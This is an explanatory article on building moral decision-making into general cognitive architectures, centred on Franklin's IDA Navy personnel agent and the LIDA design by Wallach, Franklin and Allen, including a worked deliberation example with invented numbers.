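# Building Moral Decision-Making into General Cognitive Architectures

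## Moral agents, cognitive architectures and the idea of joining them

An artificial moral agent is a program or robot built to take moral considerations into account when choosing its actions. A cognitive architecture is a general program design meant to cover all mental work, from perception to action, in any domain. Research on the two was separate for a long time, but from about 2008 several researchers tried to join them, so that one system would act on quick learned reactions and also reason with explicit moral rules.

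The fullest design came from Wendell Wallach of Yale's bioethics centre, the computer scientist Stan Franklin and the philosopher Colin Allen, who built it on LIDA, Franklin's own architecture. Near the start of *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (2010), they admitted that nobody had completed a general AI system and that no computer could make sophisticated moral decisions. They offered an account of how the parts might fit together, and most of its vocabulary came from work in machine ethics and psychology over the preceding decades.

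### What an artificial moral agent is supposed to do

Allen, Smit and Wallach, in *Artificial Morality* (2005), described a principal goal of the field as designing agents that act as if they were moral agents. This goal leaves open whether a machine can have free will or deserve blame. In *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), Allen, Wallach and Smit reported that they disagreed among themselves about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind, but they thought engineers could work on acceptable behaviour whatever the answer.

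Allen and colleagues argued that autonomous systems need more than ordinary product safety. A system that does harm in ignorance is no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire, but they thought this did little to protect the victims. To minimise harm, a system has to register possible harms and choose accordingly. They gave the example of Allen's own credit card. He drove from Texas to California without using it, and when he tried to buy fuel near the Pacific coast, the company's computer had flagged the account as suspicious. A human agent listened to his explanation on the telephone and removed the flag. The stakes were low in that case, but an automated medical system might refuse someone an operation in much the same way.

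When a machine has a narrow job, its designers can often do the moral thinking in advance. Yale Scientific gives the example of a robot that looks after elderly people, whose designers can foresee that a patient will refuse medication and program the response directly. The problem is harder when designers can't predict what situations the robot will meet, because the robot then needs its own way to judge whether an action is acceptable. Wallach and Allen called a system with that ability "functionally moral".

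From the start, researchers had no settled way to recognise success. In 2000, Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered a "moral Turing test". An interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one performed by a human and the other by a machine, with all identifying details removed. The machine fails if the interrogator can identify it more often than chance. They also saw that the test might set too low a standard, since humans often behave badly.

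### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

That paper of 2000 also supplied the field's main distinction, between two broad ways of building a moral machine. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, credited it and an earlier paper by James Gips (1991) with introducing the two approaches. In an interview for the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010), Allen recalled that he came to the subject from work on animal cognition, with some postgraduate training in computer science, and brought in Varner because Varner was an ethicist. Allen first asked the technical question of whether a computer could compute what Kant's or Bentham's theory requires.

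A top-down approach starts from a stated ethical theory or set of rules, such as utilitarianism, Kant's categorical imperative or Asimov's laws of robotics. The designer works out what information and computation the theory requires, then writes algorithms to supply them. The starting point might also be a single rule. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that a self-driving car must never strike a human. The standard objection is that moral theories make poor program specifications. Allen and colleagues observed that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions, or none at all. Some also appear impossible to compute. A program that ranked actions by all their consequences would never finish, because the consequences have no natural end. Simple rules avoid this endless calculation, but a rule general enough to state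 in advance will eventually fail to fit some case.

These objections don't rule out the top-down approach everywhere. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* argues that designers should even prefer it in settings where the ethical questions have fairly uncontroversial answers. The objections apply most strongly to a machine meant to work in any setting and with anyone.

A bottom-up approach lets moral behaviour arise from learning, feeling or evolution. The designer may still use a theory to specify what the system should achieve, but the theory does not serve as the control structure. The agent may learn by trying out courses of action and receiving rewards for praiseworthy ones, or from human demonstrations of correct decisions, as in the reinforcement-learning systems that Awad and colleagues cite. The usual worry is reliability. Childhood is the only working example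 of moral training, and Allen and colleagues pointed out how often it fails to produce good people. A trained system is also weakest on cases that differ sharply from everything in its training set, and a justified exception to a rule may be one. Wallach (2007) noted that it is difficult to evolve any complex agent inside a computer.

A hybrid combines bottom-up reactions with top-down rules. Suppose the robot carer has learned from experience to slow down and soften its voice when a patient seems distressed, and also has an explicit rule that a competent patient may refuse treatment. The learned reaction helps the robot adapt to different patients, and the rule gives it a standard for checking its conduct. The two can conflict, for example when a learned tendency to soothe and persuade begins to wear down a patient's refusal. Wallach and colleagues accepted that a hybrid must specify how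 its two kinds of process interact. This is the weak point of hybrids in general, because deciding to include both learned reactions and rules leaves most of the design undone.

### General architectures, the global workspace and levels of control

The moral programs of the 2000s were small and single-purpose. At a 2005 symposium on machine ethics, researchers presented a learning model that applied duties to questions of informed consent, a method for mechanising the logic of obligation, a neural network that evaluated ethical decisions, and a tool for analysing rules through cases. Wallach and colleagues judged the experimental systems of the time rudimentary. These programs received problems that a person had already described in the right terms. They did not have to detect that a moral problem had arisen or act once they had processed it.

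The designer of a cognitive architecture fixes the general parts (the kinds of memory, the ways of learning and the means of choosing an action) and keeps them the same for every task. The best-known examples are Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom described in 1987, and John Anderson's ACT-R. This generality belongs to the design rather than to any one running program. Wallach and colleagues stressed that each agent based on the LIDA architecture would need its own sensors, ways of acting and motivations, fitted to a particular domain. So even an architecture that could in principle support moral decisions needs further work to produce an agent that makes them.

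LIDA's overall design comes from global workspace theory, which the neuropsychologist Bernard Baars published in 1988. Baars pictured the nervous system as many specialised processes running in parallel. Some form coalitions that make sense of sensory input, while others sort through the results and pick out what needs attention. The coalitions compete to occupy what Baars called the global workspace, and the winner's contents are then broadcast to all the other processes. The broadcast recruits any processes that can help with the current situation, and in Baars's theory it is also the occasion for learning. Imminent danger should normally win the competition, though Wallach and colleagues remarked in their 2011 paper that a sudden loud noise might briefly take over even then.

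Baars meant this as a theory of consciousness, and people who build software on it call the broadcast contents "conscious". In LIDA the word means only that the contents have won the competition and been broadcast to the rest of the system, and doesn't imply that the system experiences anything. Franklin's group was one of three that had turned parts of the theory into computational models; Stanislas Dehaene and Murray Shanahan led the other two.

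The theory is attractive for moral decisions because a morally relevant fact, such as a patient starting to cry, competes for attention with everything else in the scene, and if it wins, every part of the system can use it. The theory does less to explain how a long piece of reasoning happens. In LIDA, each round of sensing, attending and acting, called a cognitive cycle, ends in the choice of an action, so a considered decision has to consist of many cycles. According to Wallach and colleagues, the challenge for their model is whether sequences of small bottom-up choices can add up to complex decision making.

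Wallach, Franklin and Allen borrowed three levels from the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman to describe what the long sequences should achieve. At the reactive level, an agent responds at once, as when the robot carer stops its arm because the patient has flinched. At the deliberative level, it compares possible actions before choosing, as the robot would need to do when deciding whether to tell a doctor about a refused dose. At the third level, the agent examines its own way of deciding. Sloman called this meta-management, but they preferred the more common term metacognition. A carer that had overridden several patients' wishes and drawn complaints might at this level reconsider how much weight it gives to a refusal. The levels also affect one another, since an agent can reinforce or inhibit its quick reactions based on their results.

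### Fast and slow moral judgment

Psychologists had meanwhile come to distinguish intuition from reasoning in moral judgment. In 2001 Jonathan Haidt proposed the social intuitionist model, in which emotionally activated intuitions determine most moral behaviour and conscious reasoning plays a smaller part than people suppose. Consistent with this, other experiments showed that priming people, or changing a minor detail of a situation, can alter how morally they behave. Also from 2001, Joshua Greene and colleagues developed a dual-process account, in which moral judgment comes from both a quick, automatic process and a slow, deliberate one. Wallach and colleagues also cited later work by Joseph Paxton and Greene that tried to restore reasoning to a central place, partly as a way to improve intuitions.

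The division between fast and slow processes only partly matches the one between bottom-up and top-down. Haidt's intuitions are fast and roughly fit the bottom-up idea of learned feeling. But in Greene's account, as Awad and colleagues summarize it, the fast process applies rules, and the slow process weighs outcomes much as a utilitarian would. A man who badly wants something he cannot afford, but leaves it on the shelf, may be following an intuitive rule against stealing. A donor with five dollars uses the slow process to compare what mosquito nets and chocolate bars would do for children in a crisis.

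LIDA's designers, by contrast, used Haidt's word "judgments" for quick choices that arise from feelings or learned habits. They put explicit rules mainly into slow deliberation, where an agent can bring a rule to attention and test a proposed action against it. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because "rule" can mean either a slow rule, which someone states and applies to a doubtful case, or a fast one, such as a prohibition absorbed so thoroughly that it works without thought. A fast rule may well have begun as a slow one. Wallach and colleagues allowed for this when they wrote that individual duties might operate reactively, and the problems they listed included how a rule could become an automatic rule of thumb.

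Awad and colleagues propose that people use slow thinking to work out when a rule should give way, either by comparing outcomes or by asking what everyone could agree to. For example, a customer who drops his spoon in a deli can probably fetch another without queuing again, even though the queuing rule has no stated exception for spoons. So a designer's claim that a system has a fast and a slow moral process does not by itself establish which one holds the rules.

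### One set of machinery or a separate check

The case for putting morality into a general architecture starts from a broad definition by Wallach and colleagues, who described ethical decision making as choosing an action where constraints, principles, values and social norms play a central role. This includes habits and snap responses as well as agonised dilemmas. An agent that deals with people needs to understand what they say, work out what they believe and want, respond to feelings and foresee results. It needs the same abilities for ordinary tasks. A designer who builds a moral agent from nothing would therefore have to build most of a general mind, and might do better to adapt an architecture that others are already constructing. This leads to the central claim that many moral decisions can use the same mechanisms as other decisions.

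The breadth of the definition makes the claim easier to defend. By 2011 the three authors were counting any choice influenced by consideration for its effects on others as a moral choice, and a choice as simple as holding a door open is unlikely to need special machinery. For harder cases, they allowed that some kinds of moral decision might need additional mechanisms, but they left the design of those aside. They also cited the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who held that a moral decision requires an appreciation of the tension between one's own interests and the needs of others, and that this would be extremely difficult to build. If McDermott is right, an agent could have all the general machinery working and still miss what makes a choice a moral one. The three authors said it was impossible to know, without building and testing a complete LIDA, whether it would show enough moral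 acumen to count as a moral agent.

In 2006, Allen and colleagues described a simpler alternative for engineers, which was to treat ethics as an additional set of constraints that the program must satisfy, like any other condition of correct operation. The system could never break hard constraints, but it could stretch soft ones in pursuit of other goals. The result would be a "bounded morality", inoffensive as long as events stay within what the designers predicted. The constraints can also be placed in a separate component that inspects each finished plan and blocks the unacceptable ones. Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" for military robots is the best-known example of this design.

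A separate check has advantages. Engineers can inspect it apart from the rest of the system, and its hard constraints take effect without having to win a competition for attention, unlike moral considerations in a global workspace. But it is limited because it comes at the end of the process. Allen and colleagues asked whether a good multipurpose robot should rush to a stranger's aid even if that delays its owner's errand. A check on finished plans would find nothing wrong with the errand. For the robot to stop and help, some earlier part of the system has to detect the stranger and propose helping.

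## IDA and LIDA: from a Navy program to a general architecture, 1998–2009

LIDA grew out of IDA, the Intelligent Distribution Agent, which Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis built for the US Navy to find sailors their next job. *IDA* (Franklin, Kelemen and McCauley, 1998) presented it as a cognitive agent architecture. The Navy wanted the task automated, and the group also wanted a working model of human cognition based on global workspace theory. IDA matters for the later moral design because it ran as code and made multi-step decisions.

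### How IDA found a sailor a job

When a sailor's tour of duty ends, the Navy assigns the sailor to a new post, or billet. About 280 personnel officers, called detailers, made these assignments. Franklin's *An Autonomous Software Agent for Navy Personnel Work* explains that one to four detailers served each community of sailors with similar jobs and pay grades, and that most communities had 500 to 2,500 members. The group built IDA for aircraft technicians and meant it to take over the detailer's whole role.

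IDA's only inputs were strings of characters from emails and Navy databases. A sailor's email gave a name, social security number and pay grade, and often a preference for some location, training or piece of equipment. If a sailor was due to move well within nine months and had not written, IDA wrote first. Messages fell into a few dozen types with fairly predictable contents, so small pieces of code could detect telltale features of the text and match it to a template without fully parsing the English.

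The program then read the sailor's personnel record and searched the list of open jobs, using hard constraints to cut it down to a few candidates. A separate module scored each candidate on issues such as moving costs and on policies such as the one that sea duty follows shore duty. There were about sixty policies in all. The module multiplied each score by a coefficient for its importance and added up the results. For a job *j* and a sailor *s*, with *n* issues and policies to consider, the calculation was:

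fitness(*j*, *s*) = c₁f₁(*j*, *s*) + c₂f₂(*j*, *s*) + … + cₙfₙ(*j*, *s*)

Each *f* measures how suitable the job is in one respect, and each *c* is the weight given to that respect. In an invented example, the sea-duty policy has a weight of 0.5, the sailor's preferred location 0.3 and moving costs 0.2. A shore job in the sailor's favourite city, with no moving costs, scores 0 on the policy and 1 on the other two, for a total of 0.5. A ship based across the country scores 1 on the policy, 0 on location and 0.5 on cost, for a total of 0.6, so it wins. If the weights for policy and location are swapped, the shore job wins by 0.7 to 0.4. The balance between the Navy's needs and the sailor's wishes therefore depended heavily on the weights.

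In *Learning High Quality Decisions with Neural Networks in "Conscious" Software Agents*, Kelemen, Franklin and Liang wrote that this module did most of the decision making and was meant to maximise the "happiness" of both the Navy and the sailor. They found the problem hard to treat as ordinary optimisation because detailers' decisions are subjective, so they proposed neural networks and related methods that could learn to make good assignments over time. They reported highly accurate classification from two of these methods.

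A job with a good fitness score could still have unworkable dates. Starting with the fittest job, IDA built a scenario in which the sailor left the old post on a certain date, took leave, travelled, perhaps trained, and arrived at the new one. The "gap" was zero if the arrival date fell inside the job's window, and grew by one for each month outside it. When the gap was too large, IDA could try another departure date, and after several failures it could drop the job. Once it had workable scenarios, it decided what to offer through a procedure of proposals and objections, which the designers of LIDA later adapted for moral deliberation.

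The sailor could accept the offer, ask for a different job, or ask to wait for the next list. For each request, IDA ran the evaluation again and replied, giving reasons if it refused. *IDA, a Software Agent Cognitive System* (Franklin, 2003) gives a sample negotiation in which a sailor wants to stay near San Diego. IDA refuses the sailor a job at a Marine base because sea duty is due, but agrees to a two-week wait for new openings. They settle on a ship that sails from San Diego. If IDA and the sailor could not agree, IDA made the assignment anyway, though the Navy wanted as few such cases as possible.

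### What the tests of IDA established

Two years into the five-year project, the Navy changed its plans and decided to give each of more than 300,000 sailors, and each command, its own agent. The group finished IDA as a basis for that system, so when Franklin reported on the project, no sailor seeking a new post had used the program. Human detailers tested it by playing sailors.

According to Franklin, the tests satisfied them, and a detailer watching IDA at work would typically nod and say, "Yes, that's how I do it." Detailers knew the job well, so their approval is some evidence that the program followed a sensible procedure, but weaker evidence that it made good assignments. Franklin gave no error rate and did not compare IDA's choices with the ones detailers had made for the same sailors. The program also did not write the final orders. Wallach and colleagues later described IDA as a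 running agent that finds new billets for sailors. The code did run, but this description could suggest that IDA had gone into service.

Franklin presented IDA's task as personnel work and didn't claim that the program reasoned morally. It applied policies that the Navy supplied. IDA could explain to a sailor why a request had failed, but Franklin described no way for it to judge whether a policy was fair or whether someone had a special claim to an exception. If a sailor had written that a parent was dying, IDA would presumably have taken this into account only if one of its templates had a place for it.

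IDA did, however, give some evidence that a long decision can consist of many small ones. Wallach and colleagues explained that in almost every cycle, IDA selected an internal action, such as adding a structure to its workspace while deliberating. A completed job offer resulted from a long series of these steps. So the method worked at least once, in a domain where the designers knew beforehand what kinds of steps a decision would need.

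### From hand-built knowledge to learning

Franklin thought the same technology could automate the work of travel agents, insurance agents, loan officers and many others who deal with clients, consult databases and follow company policy. But for each new job, someone would have to gather and encode the relevant knowledge, which he admitted would be a considerable chore. Even IDA's working memory was specialised. Because the task was routine, the designers had divided most of the workspace into registers, each reserved for one kind of data.

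In *LIDA*, Franklin, Madl and colleagues (2014) described IDA as hand-crafted and observed that building sophisticated agents by hand for complex environments is often too expensive and may be impossible. They wanted agents to acquire for themselves much of the knowledge that designers would otherwise build in. The L added to IDA's name stands for "learning", though LIDA differs from IDA in many other ways.

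The group's scientific ambitions also grew. In *The Role of Consciousness in Memory*, Franklin et al. (2005) acknowledged that the IDA model did not predict numerical data from experiments, but they valued it as a source of hypotheses about human cognition, which they considered testable in principle. LIDA is likewise both a design for software agents and a theory of how people think, and its designers often describe the two together.

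### One decision through the cognitive cycle

Wallach and colleagues give the example of someone driving to an airport. The driver has planned the route consciously, but on reaching the correct junction simply turns left. The driver has to become aware of the cross street's name, but doesn't need to think about whether to turn. Wallach and colleagues call this consciously mediated action selection, because the driver makes the choice unconsciously but uses conscious information to do it. It is a single-cycle decision, and in LIDA it would go roughly as follows.

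The cycle begins in sensory memory, where simple detectors pick out low-level features of what the driver sees. These features pass to perceptual memory, a network of nodes and links. A node can stand for an object, a category, an action or a feeling, and a link stands for a relation between nodes. Each has an activation, a number that measures how strongly it competes at that moment. The nodes for "street sign", "junction" and the name of the street become active. Everything above a threshold goes forward as the percept, which is what the driver has recognised but is not yet conscious of.

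The percept enters the workspace, where LIDA assembles a model of the current situation. The workspace is a separate store from the global workspace. The percept also cues two memory stores for events. Transient episodic memory holds recent events, and might return the driver's planning of the route that morning. Declarative memory keeps events for longer, and might return the time last year when the driver missed the turn. Structure-building codelets, small programs that each build one type of structure, combine these memories with the percept and what remains of the previous model. One codelet might connect the street name to the planned route, so that the model represents this junction as the place to turn.

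By this point the model often contains more than the agent can consider at once. Attention codelets search it for particular kinds of content, and each gathers what it finds into a coalition. One coalition might contain the junction and the planned turn, and another a song on the radio. The most salient coalition wins, and LIDA broadcasts its contents. If the song wins, the junction may still win on the next cycle, a fraction of a second later.

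The main recipient of the broadcast is procedural memory, which stores templates for actions, called schemes. Each scheme has a context, an action, an expected result and an activation value, which estimates how likely the action is to produce that result in that context. When a scheme's context matches the broadcast closely enough, the architecture copies the scheme and fills in the details, so a general scheme for turning left becomes one for turning left into a particular street. Copies from earlier cycles, such as one for continuing straight ahead, may also still be available.

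Action selection then picks a single action from these copies. The choice depends on how well each action suits the situation, the feelings attached to it, and how it relates to other actions, since some must come before others. Sensory-motor memory carries out the chosen action and sets details such as how fast and how far to turn the steering wheel. The car moves, the view changes, and further cycles deal with the new situation.

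### Other ways of acting, and the timing of the cycle

LIDA explains other actions on the same journey differently. On a straight road with little traffic, the driver makes small steering corrections without paying attention to them. Wallach and colleagues regard these as automatized actions. With practice, each action starts a process that selects the next, and conscious information becomes less necessary.

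If another car cuts in, the driver may brake and swerve at the same moment they become aware of the danger. LIDA handles this with alarms, which are learned structures in perceptual memory that can activate a scheme directly, without using the workspace or waiting for a broadcast. The scheme goes straight to execution without competing with other actions, while the normal cycle continues in parallel.

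Planning the route is slower and needs deliberation over many cycles. The driver constructs possible routes in the workspace and tries them out mentally. In LIDA, this deliberation is a sequence of internal actions, each as quick and direct as the choice to turn left.

Wallach and colleagues estimated how long these processes take in people, and offered the estimates as hypotheses. A cycle takes roughly 300 milliseconds. People could complete only about three cycles a second if each had to finish before the next began, but the designers proposed that cycles overlap, allowing five to ten a second. At the higher rate, about three would be in progress at once. The broadcasts still have to occur one at a time, because people experience a single, stable scene. Alarms seem to take less than 50 milliseconds, while deliberate decisions take seconds or much longer.

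They cited neuroscientific studies consistent with such a cycle but said that none of the evidence was conclusive. The 2014 paper estimated the cycle's length at 200 to 300 milliseconds, while *A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial*, by Franklin, Madl and colleagues, gave 200 to 500. None of these figures measures how quickly a LIDA program runs.

Franklin's *IDA on Will* gave an example of how such hypotheses could be compared with experimental data. In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues reported that a change in the brain's electrical activity begins about 550 milliseconds before a freely chosen movement. People became aware of their intention 350 to 400 milliseconds after the change began, about 200 milliseconds before they moved. Libet concluded that the brain starts a voluntary act unconsciously. Franklin suggested that the electrical change might mark only a proposal to act, which then needs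 time to reach consciousness. On this account, an objection could still stop the movement during the last 200 milliseconds.

This gave the right order of events, but Franklin saw that it didn't explain why the earlier stage lasts so much longer than the later one. He suggested that the brain needs extra time to set up the decision process, then noted that this conflicted with his own account of when people become conscious of something. The episode shows that the model can produce fairly specific claims about the mind, but also that it is easy to adjust after the results are known.

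### Feelings as the source of motivation

An agent that recognises a junction still needs a reason to prefer one action to another. In LIDA, these reasons all come from feelings. Wallach and colleagues use the word for internal states such as thirst, pain, fear and shame. They reserve "emotion" for feelings with cognitive content, such as embarrassment at having said the wrong thing. Thirst is usually only a feeling, because it doesn't need such content.

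Each feeling is a node in perceptual memory with its own identity and a fixed valence, either positive or negative. At the end of a long dive, for example, one node represents the diver's distress at having no air, and another represents the relief of the first breath. The node's activation measures how positive or negative the feeling is at that moment. An experience can activate several nodes at once, as when someone on a roller coaster feels both fear and exhilaration. LIDA puts positive and negative feelings on one numerical scale, although its designers conceded that this may be simplistic.

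Feelings enter the cycle at several points. A feeling node in the workspace can help recall past events, which may bring feelings of their own. It adds activation to any coalition that contains it, so a frightening or pleasant part of the situation has a better chance of reaching the broadcast. If a feeling in the broadcast appears in the context of a scheme, it increases that scheme's activation and makes the agent more likely to choose its action. Feelings can also influence how the agent carries out the action, just as an angry person may squeeze a can of soda harder than usual when picking it up.

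Whether a feeling makes an action more or less likely depends on which schemes contain the feeling and what the agent has learned about their results, not only on whether the feeling is positive or negative. The diver's distress is negative, but it is part of the context for coming up for air, so it should make that action more likely. Wallach and colleagues wrote that a feeling in a scheme's context implicitly raises or lowers the value of the action, so they could say that LIDA's feelings implement values without stating them as rules.

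The detailers' approval of IDA is no evidence that LIDA's feeling nodes would guide an agent well, because IDA's motivation came from built-in drives instead. These drives sent activation to any behaviour that would satisfy them. In 2003 Franklin listed the role of emotions in decision making among the features that the group had designed but not yet programmed.

### How LIDA is meant to learn

LIDA can learn from every broadcast. It creates new representations freely, then strengthens those that prove useful in later cycles and lets the rest decay. Wallach and colleagues compared this to the method computer scientists call generate and test.

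Perceptual learning changes what the agent can recognise. It can add nodes and links to perceptual memory, or adjust the base-level activation of existing ones, which measures how useful each has been. A driver who takes the same route every week might come to recognise the junction from the shop on the corner, before the sign is legible. The base-level activation of a feeling node, however, soon reaches its limit and then hardly changes.

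Episodic learning records what happened, where and when. The record first goes into transient episodic memory. Later, while the agent is offline, whatever has not decayed moves into declarative memory, where it may last a lifetime. If the driver once missed the turn and was late for a flight, a similar morning could bring back the memory and the feelings attached to it.

Procedural learning, which concerns what to do, can create new schemes or strengthen an existing one when the action has the expected result. Repeated success at the junction would raise the base-level activation of the scheme for turning there. In all these forms of learning, stronger feelings increase learning up to a point and then begin to interfere with it.

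Wallach and colleagues reported that they had designed the perceptual, episodic and procedural forms of learning and that these were in "various stages of implementation". They had not yet designed attentional learning, by which an agent would learn what deserves its attention. A moral agent that has never learned to attend to someone's distress may leave it out of its decision. Later in the same paper, they nevertheless counted attentional learning among the four kinds that set LIDA apart from other architectures. In 2014, Franklin and colleagues described learning in LIDA as still mostly conceptual.

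### What every new agent would still need

By 2010 some parts of LIDA were running, and others had been designed but not yet programmed. Wallach and colleagues still called it a computational model, arguing that they had designed every module and most of the processes for implementation. Franklin's group was working on a software framework to make particular agents easier to build.

They had postponed two abilities that seem important for moral decisions. They thought metacognition would have to wait until an agent could deliberate fully, and they had put off language until the whole model was running. IDA could correspond with sailors because their messages were so predictable, but a robot carer could not expect the same of a patient explaining why he refuses his medicine.

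Even a finished framework would need much more work. "One cannot simply implement LIDA once and for all," Wallach and colleagues wrote, because every agent needs its own sensors, ways of acting and motivations. IDA sensed text and acted by sending emails and database queries, so the robot carer could use very little of its equipment. The robot would need cameras and microphones, and schemes for lifting a cup or calling a nurse.

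Giving the carer robot motivations is harder than giving it cameras. Since all motivation in LIDA comes from feelings, the designers would have to decide which feelings the robot should have, what should activate them and how strongly they should affect its choices. If they gave it a negative feeling that becomes active when a patient is in distress, for example, it might hide bad news to keep patients calm. The general architecture provides a place for such feelings and a way for them to influence action, but the builders of each agent have to choose them.

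## The design for moral decisions in LIDA, 2010–2011

Feelings can make an agent prefer one action to another, but some decisions involve serious reasons on both sides. Wallach and colleagues described how LIDA would make such decisions from start to finish, which no earlier paper on the architecture had done. They wanted the agent to consider as much morally relevant information as it could in the time available, rather than to be a perfect utilitarian or a perfect follower of duty.

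They organised the design around six questions. Where are an agent's values kept, and how do they change? How does the agent store rules, and what brings a rule to its attention? What makes it stop to deliberate? What ends the deliberation? How can it imagine the results of an action? How does it learn from the actual results? They offered their answers as hypotheses and did not report running the design on a moral case.

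### Values as links between feelings and things

An agent's values in LIDA are links in perceptual memory between feeling nodes and the nodes for people, objects, actions and situations, rather than entries in a list. A link can form when a strong feeling and a perception occur in the same cycle. For example, if a patient cries out while a robot carer is lifting him, and this activates a negative feeling, the robot may link the feeling to that way of lifting. The link soon fades unless the patient keeps crying or the event reaches the robot's attention. Attention makes the link last, and a memory with strong feelings attached grows stronger each time it returns to attention.

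Values that form this way may not be good. Wallach and colleagues warned that negative feelings can attach automatically to anyone outside the agent's own group and produce prejudice. If most of the patients who shouted at the robot had the same accent, it might become slower to help others with that accent. In the hybrid design, explicit rules and reflection are supposed to strengthen good tendencies and weaken bad ones.

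The designers did not know how to connect a wide range of sensory input to the right nodes, or how an agent would create nodes for things it had never encountered. Codelets or a neural network could do this in principle, but both were hard to scale up with the technology of the time. The designers also asked whether a feeling represented only by a symbol or a number would have the same influence on a choice as a feeling in the body. The rest of the design works only if the number is an adequate substitute, because activation determines which considerations reach the agent's attention.

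### Proposers, objectors and supporters

LIDA makes most of its choices, including most moral ones, in a single cycle. For harder choices, its designers used William James's 1890 theory of voluntary action. Wallach and colleagues illustrate the theory with a thirsty person who thinks of orange juice, then objects that it is too sweet. The person next thinks of beer, but it is too early in the day. Then the person thinks that orange juice is more nutritious, no further objection arises, and the person drinks the juice.

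Baars had already made James's theory part of global workspace theory, and Franklin's group turned its roles into attention codelets. A proposer brings a possible action to attention, an objector brings a reason against it, and a supporter brings a reason for it. The group added a timekeeper, a codelet that measures how long a proposal has gone without an objection.

In the moral example, an employee's company has bought a licence for Photoshop, an expensive image-editing program. After getting used to it at work, the employee feels an urge to copy it onto a computer at home.

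First, a proposer wins the competition for attention, and LIDA broadcasts the idea of copying the program. The broadcast activates a deliberation scheme in procedural memory. LIDA therefore selects an internal action at the end of this cycle, which writes the proposal into the workspace, creates the timekeeper and starts the timer.

The proposal then cues semantic memory, the part of LIDA's declarative memory that holds general knowledge, including rules and duties. Because the employee already associates copying with stealing, the cue retrieves the rule against stealing, which enters the workspace as a structure of nodes and links. An objector codelet forms a coalition with the content that copying Photoshop would be stealing. When this coalition wins a later cycle, LIDA stops and resets the timer. According to Wallach and colleagues, this is how the rule affects the decision.

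A supporter next brings up the thought that the employee would use the program on projects that benefit the company, and the timer starts again. The next objection is that the employee would also use it for personal projects, and the reply is that most of the use would be for work. Supporters can also use rules. For example, an employee with a deadline might remember a duty to finish the work on time. If the timer runs out with no further objection, a scheme for copying the program enters action selection with high activation, and only a crisis or an alarm is then likely to prevent the copying.

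The design makes a rule's influence depend on what the agent associates with it. An employee could know that stealing is wrong and still never think of the rule when copying files, because they see this as normal and don't associate it with stealing.

### What starts a deliberation

LIDA could have selected copying in a single cycle, as it selects a left turn at a familiar junction. Wallach and colleagues explain that deliberation usually begins because a situation is new or seems new. No learned response fits the situation well, so it holds the agent's attention, and proposals and objections come to mind.

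In familiar situations the agent can act at once. For example, some licences allow one person to install a program both at work and at home. An employee who often has such licences could learn a scheme for copying software in those circumstances and then use it without deliberating. The agent can learn such a scheme only after it has chosen the action through deliberation at least once.

However, novelty is an imperfect sign that a decision matters morally. An employee used to generous software licences might copy a program with a strict licence because the situation resembles the usual case closely enough to activate the learned scheme. Deliberation would begin only if something drew attention to the difference.

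Wallach and colleagues wrote that moral deliberation in LIDA would need attention codelets sensitive to morally relevant information. They expected some of these to respond to the faces and voices of the people an action affects. They did not know whether the design of such codelets would differ from that of codelets that look for concrete facts. It is much harder to imagine a codelet that recognises unfairness than one that looks for the terms of a licence.

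The designers liked codelets because a builder can always add more. In their 2011 paper, Wallach and colleagues suggested that thousands of codelets might search for moral considerations at once, and that nobody would have to specify in advance which considerations bear on a situation. But attentional learning had not yet been designed, so someone would at first have to write each codelet.

### What ends it

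Proposals and objections could alternate forever. Wallach and colleagues compared this to the "what if" game described by the psychiatrist Eric Berne, and included three ways to make it less likely. First, a codelet loses some activation each time it reaches the broadcast, so it is less likely to reach it again. Second, the timer runs for slightly less time after each restart. Third, a metacognitive process could monitor the procedure and select one of the alternatives once it had gone on long enough. The group had not implemented this last process.

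Deadlines add more pressure to decide, because a codelet that tracks a deadline gains activation as the time approaches, and each reminder takes more time off the timer. The agent's attention may also shift from a weak proposal to other business, which removes the pressure. If a strong objection outlasts a proposal, the agent has to look for a better proposal. The employee might then think of asking the company to buy a second licence.

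The agent may therefore act while it still has objections. Wallach and colleagues accepted this because people seldom answer every objection to a moral decision, even when they have plenty of time.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The designers gave no figures for activation, decay or the length of the timer, so the figures below are invented to illustrate how the rules could work in the Photoshop case.

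Suppose a codelet reaches the broadcast only if its activation is above 0.40, the level of the employee's other concerns, and each broadcast lowers its activation by 0.20. The supporter starts at 0.75. The timer first runs for six cycles, and each restart shortens it by two. To keep the example simple, the proposer wins only once, and then the objector and supporter take turns. In LIDA, all the codelets would compete in every cycle. The two columns differ only in the objector's starting activation.

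| Cycle | Objector starts at 0.65 | Objector starts at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposer wins; timer starts at 6 cycles | Proposer wins; timer starts at 6 cycles |
| 2 | Objector wins with 0.65; timer stops | Objector wins with 0.85; timer stops |
| 3 | Supporter wins with 0.75; timer restarts at 4 | Supporter wins with 0.75; timer restarts at 4 |
| 4 | Objector wins with 0.45; timer stops | Objector wins with 0.65; timer stops |
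| 5 | Supporter wins with 0.55; timer restarts at 2 | Supporter wins with 0.55; timer restarts at 2 |
| 6 | Objector fails with 0.25; timer keeps running | Objector wins with 0.45; timer stops |
| 7 | Still no objection; timer runs out and the employee copies the program | Supporter fails with 0.35; timer stays stopped and the proposal lapses |

The employee copies the program in the first case and leaves it at work in the second. If the objector starts with activation *a*, its *n*th broadcast requires:

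*a* − 0.20(*n* − 1) > 0.40

To stop the employee from copying the program, the objector has to win a third time, which requires a starting activation above 0.80.

The timer can also matter. If the supporter started at 0.85, it could win three times. The third restart would set the timer to zero cycles, so the employee would copy the program at once, however strong the objector was. Wallach and colleagues mention no minimum timer length that would prevent this. They wrote that impatience makes a decision easier to reach, but under their rules it does so by making the current proposal easier to accept. A refusal would benefit from the timer in the same way only if it took the form of a proposal, such as a plan to use the program only at the office.

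### Whether persistence or moral weight decides

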